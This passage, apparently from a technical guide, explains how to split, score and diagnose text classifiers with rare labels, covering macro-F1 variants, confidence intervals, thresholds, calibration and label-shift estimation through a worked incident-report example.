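The usual solution is iterative stratification, which Sechidis and colleagues introduced in 2011 and Szymański and Kajdanowicz (2017) describe in *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data*. The algorithm first calculates how many texts with each label every part of the data should receive. It then takes the label with the fewest unassigned texts and gives each of those texts to the part furthest below its target for that label. If parts tie, it chooses the one that needs the most texts overall, and if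 they still tie, it chooses at random. It updates the targets, moves on to the next rarest label, and distributes the texts without labels at the end. Rare labels go first because frequent ones leave enough texts to correct any imbalance later.

Szymański and Kajdanowicz extend the method to pairs of labels, which matter to classifiers that learn which labels occur together. When the emails were divided into ten parts without regard to labels, the average part lacked 65 percent of the label pairs. Iterative stratification lowered this to 60 percent, and the version for pairs lowered it to 58 percent. No method could get close to zero, since a pair that occurs in three texts must be missing from at least seven of the ten parts. For very large label sets, *Novel split quality measures for stratified multilabel Cross Validation* (2021) describes a faster method, but this method has three settings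 to tune and produces only a training set and a test set.

Stratification conflicts with a chronological split. If the company pooled both years of incident reports and stratified them, label A would have the same share in the training and test sets, so the test would not reflect its fall from 60 to 45 percent. A stratified split hides changes in label frequency even more thoroughly than a random one. Mu and colleagues split each label's texts by date separately in the rumour collections, which preserves the label shares but is not truly chronological.

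The company can keep its chronological cut and still account for rare labels. It can compare several cut dates and pick one that leaves enough examples on both sides, or lengthen the test period. It can also stratify within the training period, for example to compare settings by cross-validation before a final check on later reports. If label E makes up 5 percent of next year's reports, a test set of 2,000 will contain about 100 examples of it without stratification. For a much rarer label, the company could search the later reports for likely examples and have people label them. It should score these separately, because adding them to the main test set would distort the label shares, and a keyword search tends to find the easiest examples to recognise.

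## Scoring rare labels

About 100 of the company's 2,000 later test reports carry label E. Their effect on the result depends on which score we use. Suppose the classifier has the same recalls as before and gives the following results.

| Label | Test reports | Reports given this label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1,030 | 855 | 83% | 95% | 0.89 |
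| B | 500 | 535 | 425 | 79% | 85% | 0.82 |
| C | 300 | 278 | 210 | 76% | 70% | 0.73 |
| D | 200 | 131 | 100 | 76% | 50% | 0.60 |
| E | 100 | 26 | 20 | 77% | 20% | 0.32 |

### What each score rewards

Accuracy is 1,610/2,000, or 80.5 percent. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that micro-F1 equals accuracy when each text has exactly one label, because every mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another. Classifying ten more reports correctly raises accuracy by half a percentage point, whatever their labels.

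Balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, is the unweighted average of the recalls, here 64 percent. Ten more correct E reports would raise it by 2 points, and ten more correct A reports by 0.2. Opitz describes it as the chance of a correct answer if one picks a label at random and then a text with that label. It does not depend on the label frequencies. If the reports still had the label shares of the training data, accuracy would be 87.5 percent, but balanced accuracy would stay at 64 percent. A program that always answers A gets 45 percent accuracy on the later reports, but its balanced accuracy is 20 percent, the same as for random guessing among the five labels.

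Balanced accuracy gives little weight to false alarms for a rare label. Suppose a new version of the classifier finds ten more E reports but mislabels 90 A reports as E. Recall rises by 10 points on E and falls by 10 points on A, so balanced accuracy doesn't change. But precision on E drops from 77 to 24 percent, and macro-F1, the average of the five F1 scores, falls from 0.67 to 0.65.

Macro-F1 depends on label frequencies because precision does. If the labels had the same shares as in training, only 1 percent of reports would carry E, and precision on E would be 47 percent even if the classifier treated each kind of report as before. Weighted F1, which weights each label's F1 by its number of test texts, is 0.79 here, close to accuracy. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and shows that an additional error can sometimes raise weighted F1.

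An average over all labels can still hide poor results on rare ones, so a benchmark should also report scores for each group of labels. If D and E form the tail, their average recall is 35 percent, compared with 83 percent for A, B and C. Pooling the 300 tail reports gives 40 percent, because D has twice as many reports as E. Either method is defensible if the benchmark states which it uses.

A worst-group score is the lowest result for any label, site or group of people. It suits a service that has to meet a minimum standard for everyone, but it tends to be too low by chance, as does the 10th-percentile score in WILDS. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 80 percent at each of eight sites, and is tested on 100 reports from each, its lowest measured accuracy will be about 74 percent on average. The geometric mean of the recalls, which Opitz suggests when a classifier must work for every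 label, is a compromise between the lowest recall and the average. It is 56 percent here, and falls to zero if the classifier misses every case of some label.

| Score | Value here | Suits a user who |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | finds all mistakes equally costly and expects the same mix of labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | does not know the future mix and minds misses most |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | cares equally about every label and minds false alarms too |
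| Average recall on D and E | 35% | needs to know how the tail is doing |
| Lowest recall | 20% | has to guarantee a minimum for every label |

The choice of score can decide who wins a competition. Opitz recomputed the results of a 2017 contest in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. Two systems tied for first on the official score, balanced accuracy, with 68.1 percent. The fifth-place system scored 66.9 percent, but it had the highest accuracy, and its lowest recall on any class was 64 percent, compared with 51 percent for both winners. Someone who didn't know what mix of classes to expect might well have chosen it. Opitz also read 42 overview papers from the same series of contests. Only 10 gave a formula for their score, and 31 gave no argument for choosing it, or just a phrase such as "as is standard".

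When texts can have several labels, micro-F1 and accuracy come apart. Write TP, FP and FN for the numbers of correct labels, false alarms and misses, each summed over all labels:

micro-F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula leaves out correct decisions not to assign a label, the decisions that made accuracy so uninformative in the fire example. Micro-F1 still mostly measures performance on frequent labels. In *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), the best model that generates codes for MIMIC-III notes has a micro-F1 of 56.6 and a macro-F1 of 11.7, both out of 100.

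### Two formulas called macro-F1

Some papers average precision and recall separately over the labels and compute macro-F1 as the harmonic mean of the two averages, instead of averaging the labels' F1 scores. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview of scores, defines macro-F1 this way.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts with label X and 100 with label Y. A classifier assigns X to 100 of the X texts and Y to everything else. Label X has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, while Y has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Both labels have an F1 score of 0.18, so the mean F1 is also 0.18. But precision and recall each average 0.55 across the two labels, so an F1 score computed from those averages is 0.55, even though the classifier mislabels 900 of the 1,100 texts.

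*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the second formula never gives a lower value than the first, that the two agree only when precision equals recall for every label, and that the gap can approach 0.5. The second formula favours classifiers that overuse some labels and underuse others. For the incident reports, it gives 0.70 instead of 0.67. In simulations with moderately uneven labels and evenly spread errors, Opitz and Burst found gaps of up to about 2 points, enough to reverse the order of two similar systems. They recommend averaging the F1 scores, since people usually choose macro-F1 to give every label equal weight.

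Confusion over the two formulas has had practical consequences. Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 contest that tuned its system on one and learned afterwards that the organisers had used the other.

### Labels absent from the test set

If a label has no test texts and the classifier never assigns it, its F1 is 0/0. Scoring software usually counts this as zero, counts it as one, or leaves the label out of the average. For example, if three of five labels occur in the test set with an average F1 of 0.50, and the other two have an F1 of 0/0, the macro-F1 is 0.50 when those two are left out, 0.30 when they count as zero, and 0.70 when they count as one.

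In medical coding, the way macro-F1 handled labels absent from the test set distorted published results for years. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) retrained earlier models under identical conditions and found that previous work had calculated macro-F1 badly. Correcting the calculation doubled the score. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) adopt the same practice in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* and describe it as averaging only over labels that occur in the evaluation set. The score would be expected to double if about half the codes had been absent from the test set and had counted as zero.

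Edin and colleagues also blamed some of the weak results on badly configured models and poorly sampled splits, and they used stratified sampling for their own comparison. Even with these fixes, every model did poorly on rare codes. Long documents, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing errors, made hardly any difference. According to *Code Like Humans* (2025), Edin and colleagues found that a code's F1 rises with the logarithm of its number of training examples until about 100 examples, then levels off. Going from 10 to 20 examples would then help about as much as going from 40 to 80.

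Leaving out absent labels also has drawbacks. If texts can have several labels, the score ignores false alarms on absent labels, so a classifier can wrongly add an unused code to hundreds of notes without lowering its score. Counting these false alarms would reveal the problem. The average also covers different labels in different test sets. If site 1 has all five incident labels and site 2 has no E reports, site 2 will probably get the higher macro-F1 because it lacks the hardest label. To compare sites or years, the company should average over the labels that occur in all of them and report the rest separately.

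### Precision at k

A cataloguer who sees five suggested headings for a book wants to know how many of the five are right. Precision at k measures this:

P@k = (number of correct labels among the k highest-scored) / k

*Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) traces the use of precision at k in medical coding to a situation where a coder reviews a fixed number of suggestions. The value of k should match both that number and the number of labels that texts have. *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?* (2021) uses k = 8 and k = 15 for the full code list, because most documents have no more than 20 codes. If a note has only three codes, its precision at 8 cannot exceed 3/8, even with a perfect ranking.

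Precision at k gives no extra credit for a rare label, and Wydmuch (2021) observes in *Propensity-scored Probabilistic Label Trees* that many models for very large label sets do well by concentrating on frequent labels. Correct predictions can also count as errors when the labels are incomplete. For example, nobody checks half a million Wikipedia categories for every article, so many categories that apply are missing from the data.

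In 2016, Himanshu Jain and colleagues proposed a correction for missing labels. It assumes that the recorded labels are all correct but that some true ones are missing. The propensity of a label, p, is the probability that someone recorded it, given that it applies. The corrected score counts each recorded hit as 1/p:

PSP@k = (1/k) × Σ 1/p_j, summed over the recorded labels among the top k

Suppose a heading applies to 100 books, its propensity is 0.25, and a classifier suggests it for all 100. Only 25 of the suggestions match the catalogue, but each counts as 4, so the total is 100, the number of correct suggestions.

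The correction works only if the propensities are right, and in most collections nobody knows them. Jain and colleagues estimated them from label frequency. If n is the number of training texts and N_j the number with label j, their formula amounts to

p_j = 1 / (1 + (ln n − 1) × ((b + 1) / (N_j + b))^a)

They fitted a and b to one Wikipedia and one Amazon dataset, and suggested the averages, a = 0.55 and b = 1.5, for datasets without such evidence. With these averages and 15,500 training texts, a correct prediction has a weight of 9.6 for a label with one training text, 2.1 for a label with 100, and 1.3 for a label with 1,000. Because the score gives rare labels large weights, researchers began to use it to measure performance on them.

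Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022), in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*, object to nearly every step. The formula's result depends on the size of the dataset. Copying every text ten times adds no information about how often labels go missing, yet it lowers the weight of the rarest label above from 9.6 to 5.7. The Wikipedia estimate was based on the category hierarchy, assuming that an article in a category also belongs to every category above it. When Schultheis and colleagues repeated the procedure, only about 40,000 of 500,000 categories had enough subcategories to be used, and labels of similar frequency had very different propensities. Whether a label is missing probably also depends on the text. For example, an article is unlikely to lack the category "Italy" if the word is in its title, but might if the word never appears.

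The clearest sign that the formula's propensities are wrong is that its weights can produce impossible results. An estimate of precision over a whole dataset should lie between 0 and 100 percent, allowing for sampling error. With these weights, one classifier's precision at 1 was 197 percent on a Wikipedia dataset and 326 percent on an Amazon one. Papers usually divide the score by the highest value any classifier could have reached on the data, which turns these figures into 31 and 30 percent. Dividing by this constant doesn't change how the classifiers rank, but the result no longer estimates precision, and readers can't see that the propensities were wrong.

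Wrong propensities can also rank a worse classifier above a better one. Schultheis and colleagues deleted labels from product descriptions according to Jain's formula, then scored two classifiers with a different propensity formula. The better classifier, with a true precision at 1 of 86.3 percent, scored 183, while the other, at 78.9 percent, scored 389.

The formula can still be useful for training. On a set of user ratings, training with its default values raised true precision at 1 from 60.8 to 66.0 percent, though training with propensities measured on that dataset raised it to 73.7 percent. The propensities could be measured because some users had rated randomly chosen items. Schultheis and colleagues recommend collecting at least a small test set of this kind. A library could have cataloguers check a random sample of headings against a few hundred books.

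For the separate aim of rewarding rare labels, they suggest macro-F1, openly chosen weights, or coverage, which is the share of labels that the classifier gets right at least once. Coverage is easy to understand, but it rises with the size of the test set and ignores false alarms, so it should be reported with a second score.

### How much ten cases can show

If the classifier finds 2 of 10 E reports, its measured recall is 20 percent, but its true recall could be very different. The textbook interval, 20 percent plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −5 to 45 percent, which is absurd at the lower end. The Wilson interval behaves better with small numbers. With measured recall r, n cases and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

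[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95 percent Wilson interval for 2 of 10 is about 6 to 51 percent. For 20 of 100 it is 13 to 29 percent, and for 200 of 1,000 it is 18 to 23 percent.

The Wilson formula applies only to simple proportions, so it doesn't work for macro-F1. The company can instead draw 2,000 reports at random from its 2,000 test reports, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores form an interval. If reports can have several labels, the company draws each report with all its labels, because errors within a report tend to occur together.

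Related documents need the same treatment. Suppose the 100 E reports describe only 20 incidents, five reports to each, and results within an incident have a correlation of 0.5. The reports then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval around 20 percent widens from 13–29 to about 10–36. Drawing whole incidents accounts for this correlation. For a claim about new sites, the company would have to draw whole sites, and it has only eight.

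Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of test cases. If the classifier finds 0 of 10 reports labeled E, every resample gives zero and the resampling interval has no width, whereas the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28 percent. A label with a single test report is absent from about 37 percent of the resamples, so the designer also has to decide beforehand how to treat labels that disappear.

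A comparison of two classifiers on the same texts should use the texts on which they differ. Suppose one finds 20 of 100 E reports and the other finds 30. Their Wilson intervals overlap. But if the second finds the same 20 and ten more, it is right in all ten disagreements, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 500 times. If only 15 of the reports they find are the same, the second is right in 15 of 20 disagreements, which is much weaker evidence that it is better.

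None of these intervals covers variation in training. Neural networks start from random weights and are trained on texts in random order, so two runs on the same data give different classifiers. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) left out PLM-ICD, then considered one of the best medical coding models, because its scores on the study's data were far below published ones. Others had already reported that its training was unstable and depended on the random seed, the number that fixes these random choices. The researchers chose not to try seeds until one worked. The best score from many seeds is partly luck, as is the best score from many cut-offs.

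Henning and colleagues trained most of their models five times. On RCV1, a collection of about 800,000 news stories with 103 topic labels, ordinary training of BERT gave a micro-F1 of 86.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a macro-F1 of 67.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Scores that depend on rare labels are therefore likely to vary more between runs. These standard deviations measure only the variation between training runs and leave out the uncertainty from having a small test sample. More runs on the same 10 test cases would not narrow the range of 6 to 51 percent.

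How many test cases a rare label needs depends on the claim.

| Claim about label E | E reports needed | Test reports if E is 5% | Test reports if E is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall near 20%, within 10 points | about 60 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Recall near 20%, within 5 points | about 250 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Recall differs between two years, 20% against 30% | about 290 in each year | 5,800 in each year | 29,000 in each year |

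All three rows assume independent reports. The last row gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual test at the 5 percent level. A claim of near-perfect recall needs a different calculation. Finding 29 of 29 cases is just enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a classifier's recall is above 90 percent.

Most labels in a vocabulary of thousands have too few test cases to be scored individually. With three test cases, one can learn almost nothing about a classifier's performance on a single label, but pooling a thousand such labels gives 3,000 cases, enough to estimate performance on the group fairly precisely. A benchmark should therefore report a score for the group and not for each rare label.

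### Decision thresholds

Moving the decision threshold, the cut-off on a classifier's confidence scores, can change macro-F1 a great deal even when the model stays the same.

If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is about half the highest F1 that the label can reach. F1 is twice the number of correct assignments divided by the sum of the number of assignments and the number of texts that have the label. Assigning the label to one more text, which has it with probability p, adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore about 0.45 for a frequent label that can reach an F1 of 0.9, and about 0.1 for a rare one that can reach 0.2.

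A threshold of 0.5 is therefore too high for any label with imperfect scores, and far too high for rare labels. Suppose 100 test texts have the same rare label. At 0.5, the classifier finds 20 of them with 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.32. At 0.15, it finds 45 with 55 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.45. If most labels are rare and behave like this one, macro-F1 rises by more than a tenth. Users may not be better off, however, because more than half of the assignments are now wrong.

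*BERT for Long Documents* (2022) follows a common practice in medical coding and searches for the single threshold that gives the highest micro-F1 on the validation set, so frequent codes largely determine the result. Separate thresholds for each label would suit macro-F1 better, but a rare label may have only three validation examples, and a threshold fitted to so few is mostly noise. Using one threshold for each band of label frequency is a reasonable compromise.

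Edin and colleagues tuned the threshold for every model they compared, and anyone comparing classifiers should do the same. If one team tunes its threshold and another leaves it at 0.5, the first team may score higher even if its model is worse. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this problem because it summarises performance over all thresholds. However, users work with a particular threshold, and one chosen on last year's texts may work poorly on next year's.

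### Calibration with many labels

The rule for thresholds depends on accurate probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the labels apply. For example, about 80 percent of the texts it scores 0.8 for a label should have that label. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into bins by score. It averages the gap between each bin's average score and the share of its texts that have the label, usually weighting by bin size.

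Henning and colleagues argue that when there are many labels, pooling them before sorting predictions into bins lets errors cancel, since scores that are too high for one label can offset scores that are too low for another. They therefore compute the error for each label separately. However, nearly all the scores for a rare label are close to zero, so bins of equal width leave only a few predictions scattered over the higher scores. On RCV1, 73 percent of the non-empty bins held ten predictions or fewer.

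Bins with equal numbers of predictions can hide overconfidence on a rare label. Suppose a classifier correctly gives a label a score of 0 on 9,900 texts, and gives it a score of 0.9 on another 100, of which only 50 have the label. Texts that score 0.9 therefore have the label only half the time. With ten bins of 1,000 texts, nine show no error. The tenth mixes the 100 high scores with 900 zeros, so its average score is 0.09, the share of its texts that have the label is 0.05, and the overall calibration error is 0.4 percentage points.

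Henning and colleagues instead use a measure they call ECE_ML. They bin scores of 0.5 and above separately from scores below 0.5, normally with five bins for each group, and take the unweighted average of the gaps. In the example, the five upper bins would each have a gap of about 40 points and the five lower bins would have none, so the error would be about 20 points. Changing the number of bins and the minimum bin size did not change the ranking of the models they compared.

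They then used it to compare ways of improving results on rare labels. The table gives results for BERT on RCV1, where rare labels have fewer than 100 training texts. These labels average almost 1,600 test texts each, so their results are far more reliable than those for rare labels in most collections.

| Training method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Calibration error, all labels | Calibration error, rare labels |
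|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2 | 67.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Extra weight on texts that have a label, same for all labels | 85.9 | 68.7 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Extra weight depending on label frequency | 84.0 | 67.2 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Oversampling rare labels | 86.2 | 68.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 86.7 | 68.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

Focal loss gives less weight in training to examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. It was the only method in the table that improved both F1 and calibration. Oversampling and uniform weights gained as much macro-F1 but made the probabilities less accurate, presumably because training on inflated numbers of rare labels leads the model to assign them too much probability. Henning and colleagues write that reweighting improves performance, but the frequency-dependent version in the table lowered both F1 scores. The gains in macro-F1 are small,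 at 0.9 points, compared with a standard deviation between runs of 0.4 to 0.9. Most of the differences in calibration are larger than the variation between runs.

They also tested two large language models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on 5,000 RCV1 stories. Showing the models similar training examples raised macro-F1 by about 20 points, but fine-tuned classifiers were still more accurate, and the BERT-based ones were better calibrated. Newer language models might do better.

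The patterns on MIMIC-III, which has 8,930 codes, were similar, except that many codes with between 10 and 100 training notes had calibration errors near zero. This result calls for caution, since some of these codes were easy to recognise but others had low errors because the classifier never assigned them. If a code applies to 1 note in 10,000 and the classifier always gives it a probability of 0.0001, its calibration is perfect but its recall is zero.

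## Finding out why a score fell

Suppose the company's classifier was 87.5 percent accurate on held-out reports from the training period but is only 74 percent accurate on reports from a year later. The mix of labels may have changed, the later reports may be harder for any classifier, the training data may be out of date, or the people who labelled the later reports may have made more mistakes. Retraining helps with only some of these causes. The company should start with the checks that need only arithmetic, since they take the least work, and leave rereading reports for last.

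### The effect of label shift

Accuracy is the sum of each label's share p_k times its recall r_k:

accuracy = Σ p_k × r_k

With the training shares, accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.20, or 87.5 percent. With the later shares and the same recalls, it is 80.5 percent, as A, the easiest label, now makes up 45 percent of reports instead of 60. Balanced accuracy stays at 64 percent. Label shift therefore accounts for 7 of the 13.5 points lost, and the other 6.5 need another explanation.

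To check whether a label shift alone explains the lower score, the company should compare recall label by label. A fixed classifier's recall on a label depends only on what the texts with that label look like, so a change in label frequencies alone cannot affect it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cautions that if a classifier keeps learning in use, its recall can rise and fall with the label frequencies, because both follow the same stream of texts.

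Suppose the later recalls for A to E are 90, 80, 60, 35 and 20 percent. Their average, weighted by the later shares, is the measured 74 percent, and balanced accuracy has fallen to 57 percent. The classifier has become worse at A, B, C and D. Its recall on E looks unchanged, but with about 100 E reports, a drop of several points could easily go unnoticed.

The division into 7 and 6.5 points depends on the order of the calculation. If we change the recalls before the label shares, the recalls account for 5.9 points and the shares for 7.6. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles this with the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here that gives 7.3 points for the shares and 6.2 for the recalls. The order makes little difference in this example, but it can matter when both changes are large.

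Precision can change under pure label shift because a label's false positives come from texts with other labels. In an example from *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, a classifier mistakes a quarter of the texts with label 1 for label 2, a quarter of those with label 2 for label 3, and a quarter of those with label 3 for label 1. The label shares then move from 50, 25 and 25 percent to 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. Accuracy and the recall for every label stay at 75 percent. But the classifier now mistakes more label 3 texts for label 1 because there are more of them, so precision on label 1 falls from 86 to 80 percent, even though label 1 is as common as before. Macro-F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.71. A drop in macro-F1 therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has become worse at recognising any label.

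### Estimating label frequencies without labels

The calculation above needs the later label shares, but the company may not have labelled any later reports yet. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the shares from the classifier's outputs. The method needs a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to texts of each true label. Here is one for the incident reports, measured on held-out reports from the training period.

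| True label | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D | Output E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| B | 11.0% | 85.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| C | 15.0% | 11.7% | 70.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| D | 22.5% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| E | 30.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 20.0% |

Let s_i be the share of new reports that the classifier labels i, M_ij the share of reports with true label j that it labels i, and q_j the unknown share of label j. Then

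s_i = Σ_j M_ij × q_j

The company can count the s_i without labelling anything and take the M_ij from the table. With five labels, this gives five equations for five unknowns. A year later, the classifier labels 51.5 percent of reports A, 26.8 percent B, 13.9 percent C, 6.6 percent D and 1.3 percent E. Solving the equations gives the true shares, which are 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Counting outputs alone would have missed almost three quarters of the E reports. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the company knows its pattern of errors and that pattern differs enough between labels for the equations to have one solution.

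The method assumes pure label shift. If reports with label A have changed so that the classifier labels an extra 5 percent of them C, the equations count those outputs as real C reports, and the estimate for C comes out about 3 points too high. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for this by weighting the old reports to match the estimated label shares and comparing them with the new ones. If only the label shares have changed, the two sets should look alike, apart from sampling error. A clear difference in vocabulary or length means that the texts within some labels have changed.

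Rare labels make the estimate unstable. In the later sample of 2,000 reports, the classifier labels 26 reports E, of which 20 are correct. Since it finds only a fifth of the E reports, each additional E output raises the estimate by about five reports. Chance variation of five outputs either way moves the estimate from 100 to about 75 or 125. Uncertainty in the matrix affects the estimate even more. If the 20 percent recall comes from finding 2 of 10 held-out E reports, the true recall could be from 6 to 51 percent, and the estimated share of E from about 2 to 17 percent.

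Lipton and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios between new and old label shares. The bound is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix whose cells hold shares of all texts. σ is close to zero when the matrix is nearly impossible to invert. Even a perfect classifier has a σ of only 0.01, the rarest label's share of the training data. The classifier in the table has a σ of about 0.002, so its bound is about 25 times larger. If the classifier never outputs E, σ is zero and the equations have no unique solution.

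The estimate can be negative. Suppose a later sample has no E reports. Based on the matrix, we expect five false alarms for E, but only one occurs. The equations then give about −20 E reports. When Lipton and colleagues retrain a classifier with weights based on the estimates, they set negative weights to zero.

They propose three remedies for a label that the classifier never outputs. The first is to average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its top labels, since a report can raise the probability of E without making E the top label. The second is to merge the rare labels into one, which protects the estimates for the other labels but no longer gives a separate frequency for each rare one. The third is to use a pseudo-inverse, which picks one solution when many fit. In this example, D was four times as common as E in training but only twice as common a year later. If the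 two were merged, the mix of reports under the merged label would therefore change, and the label-shift assumption would no longer hold exactly.

### When the texts also change

Lipton and colleagues tested their method on images with simulated label shifts. In practice, the texts within each label usually change at the same time as the label frequencies. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) call this combination relaxed label shift in *RLSbench*. Under their definition, the label frequencies can change freely while the inputs within each label change only moderately. They took 14 datasets with natural differences between domains, resampled the test data to produce mild to severe changes in label frequency, and obtained 560 pairs of training and test distributions.

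"RLSbench: Domain Adaptation Under Relaxed Label Shift" compares 13 domain adaptation methods, most of which train on unlabelled examples from the new domain as well as labelled ones from the old. Many beat ordinary training when label frequencies barely changed but did worse than it when they changed a lot. Two corrections often raised the methods' accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts and changed it by less than half a point when there was none. The first balances the labels during training, using the classifier's own guesses for the unlabelled examples. The second estimates the new label frequencies, using methods designed for cases where only those frequencies change, and adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match.

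For a classifier trained on unbalanced data, the adjustment multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one. Suppose the incident classifier gives one report a probability of 0.60 for A, 0.25 for D and 0.15 for E. The ratios are 0.75, 2.5 and 5, so the products are 0.45, 0.63 and 0.75. Dividing each product by their sum makes E the most likely label, at 41 percent.

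On text, ordinary training followed by this adjustment, without any domain adaptation, worked best overall. The evidence is narrow because CivilComments is the only one of the 14 datasets made up of ordinary text. Garg and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the frequency estimates depends on how the inputs within each label change, and they have no theory that predicts when the estimation will fail.

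Other estimation methods may work better than the confusion matrix. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which expectation-maximisation, the approach behind SLD, did significantly better once the classifier's probabilities were recalibrated. The paper's own method did better still, but only in tests on images. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for the observation that maximum-likelihood estimates, which expectation-maximisation computes, are robust to some violation of the assumption.

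Knowing the exact label frequencies would not be enough if the data within each class also changed. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) simulates five classes and spreads the points within each class slightly further apart in the test data. A procedure designed to be right 90 percent of the time fell short of that at every sample size, even when it used the true label weights. An estimate from unlabelled reports is therefore good enough for the company to raise an alarm, but confirming it requires labels on a random sample of later reports.

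### Comparing with a classifier trained on the new texts

The later reports may also be harder for any classifier, which would explain some of the remaining 6.5 points without any fault in the training data. The company can check this by comparing its classifier with one trained on later reports, as Wild-Time does in its mixed split.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define two measures for comparisons of this kind. The source is the domain that supplied the training data, and the target is the new domain:

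source drop = score on the source − score on the target

target drop = score of a target-trained model on the target − score of the source-trained model on the target

A model might score 92 on its source domain and 86 on the target, where a target-trained model scores 87. The source drop is then 6 points (92 − 86) and the target drop is 1 point (87 − 86). The other 5 points are the difference between the two models' scores in their home domains. The target seems to be harder, and replacing the training data with target data would gain only about a point.

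The source drop can also hide a problem when the target is easier than the source. A model that scores 80 on the source and 84 on the target has a source drop of −4, which looks like good transfer. But if a model trained on the target scores 92 there, the first model is losing 8 points.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models that were either fine-tuned or large language models given a few examples in the prompt. Both kinds of model performed worse when the domain changed. The fine-tuned models did better on their own domains, but the large language models often did better on new ones. Many large source drops came from moving to a harder domain rather than from poor transfer.

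That finding is about individual pairs of domains. If a study tests every domain as both source and target, the average source drop and the average target drop are equal, because both are calculated by subtracting the same cross-domain scores from the same set of in-domain scores. A benchmark therefore needs to report both drops for each pair, since the average alone cannot show which domains are hard and which transfers are poor.

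The target drop comes out too small if the target-trained classifier has less training data than the one trained on old reports. Part of the target-trained classifier's advantage may also come from label shift, as in the mixed split. To remove this effect, the company can resample the old reports to match the later label shares before training. If it has only 100 old E reports and E's later share is 5 percent, it can draw at most 2,000 old reports without duplicates, to compare with 2,000 later ones.

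We also can't tell from a small target drop why the target is hard. The later reports may be short and vague, or their labels may be full of mistakes that no classifier could predict.

### Changed texts or changed labels

When later labels are available, the company can ask how much of the added error comes from a different mix of reports and how much from a change in which labels similar reports receive. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, answer this by comparing error rates on the kinds of input that occur in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of an input x, they define a shared population in which x has a frequency proportional to

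p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An input is common in the shared population only if it is common in both datasets. Suppose the company's reports come in three formats.

| Format | Old share | New share | Shared population | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short form | 80% | 40% | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Long narrative | 20% | 40% | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| Phone transcript | 0% | 20% | 0% | unknown | 50% |

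The overall error rate rises from 14 to 30 percent. Applying the old error rates to the shared population gives 16.7 percent, and applying the new ones gives 20 percent. The increase of 16 points therefore has three parts:

- 2.7 points (14 to 16.7) because reports of a familiar but harder kind have become more common
- 3.3 points (16.7 to 20) because the classifier makes more errors on the same kinds of report
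- 10 points (20 to 30) because of reports that were rare or absent in the old data

Reweighting the old training data may recover the 2.7 points, since the company already has long narratives. To address the 10 points, it needs labelled phone transcripts. For the 3.3 points, it should look for a change in labelling or for important information missing from the classifier's input.

Real texts don't divide neatly into three types, so Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Each old input's weight rises with its estimated probability of being new, and each new input's weight rises with its estimated probability of being old. Inputs count most when the domain classifier can't confidently label them as old or new.

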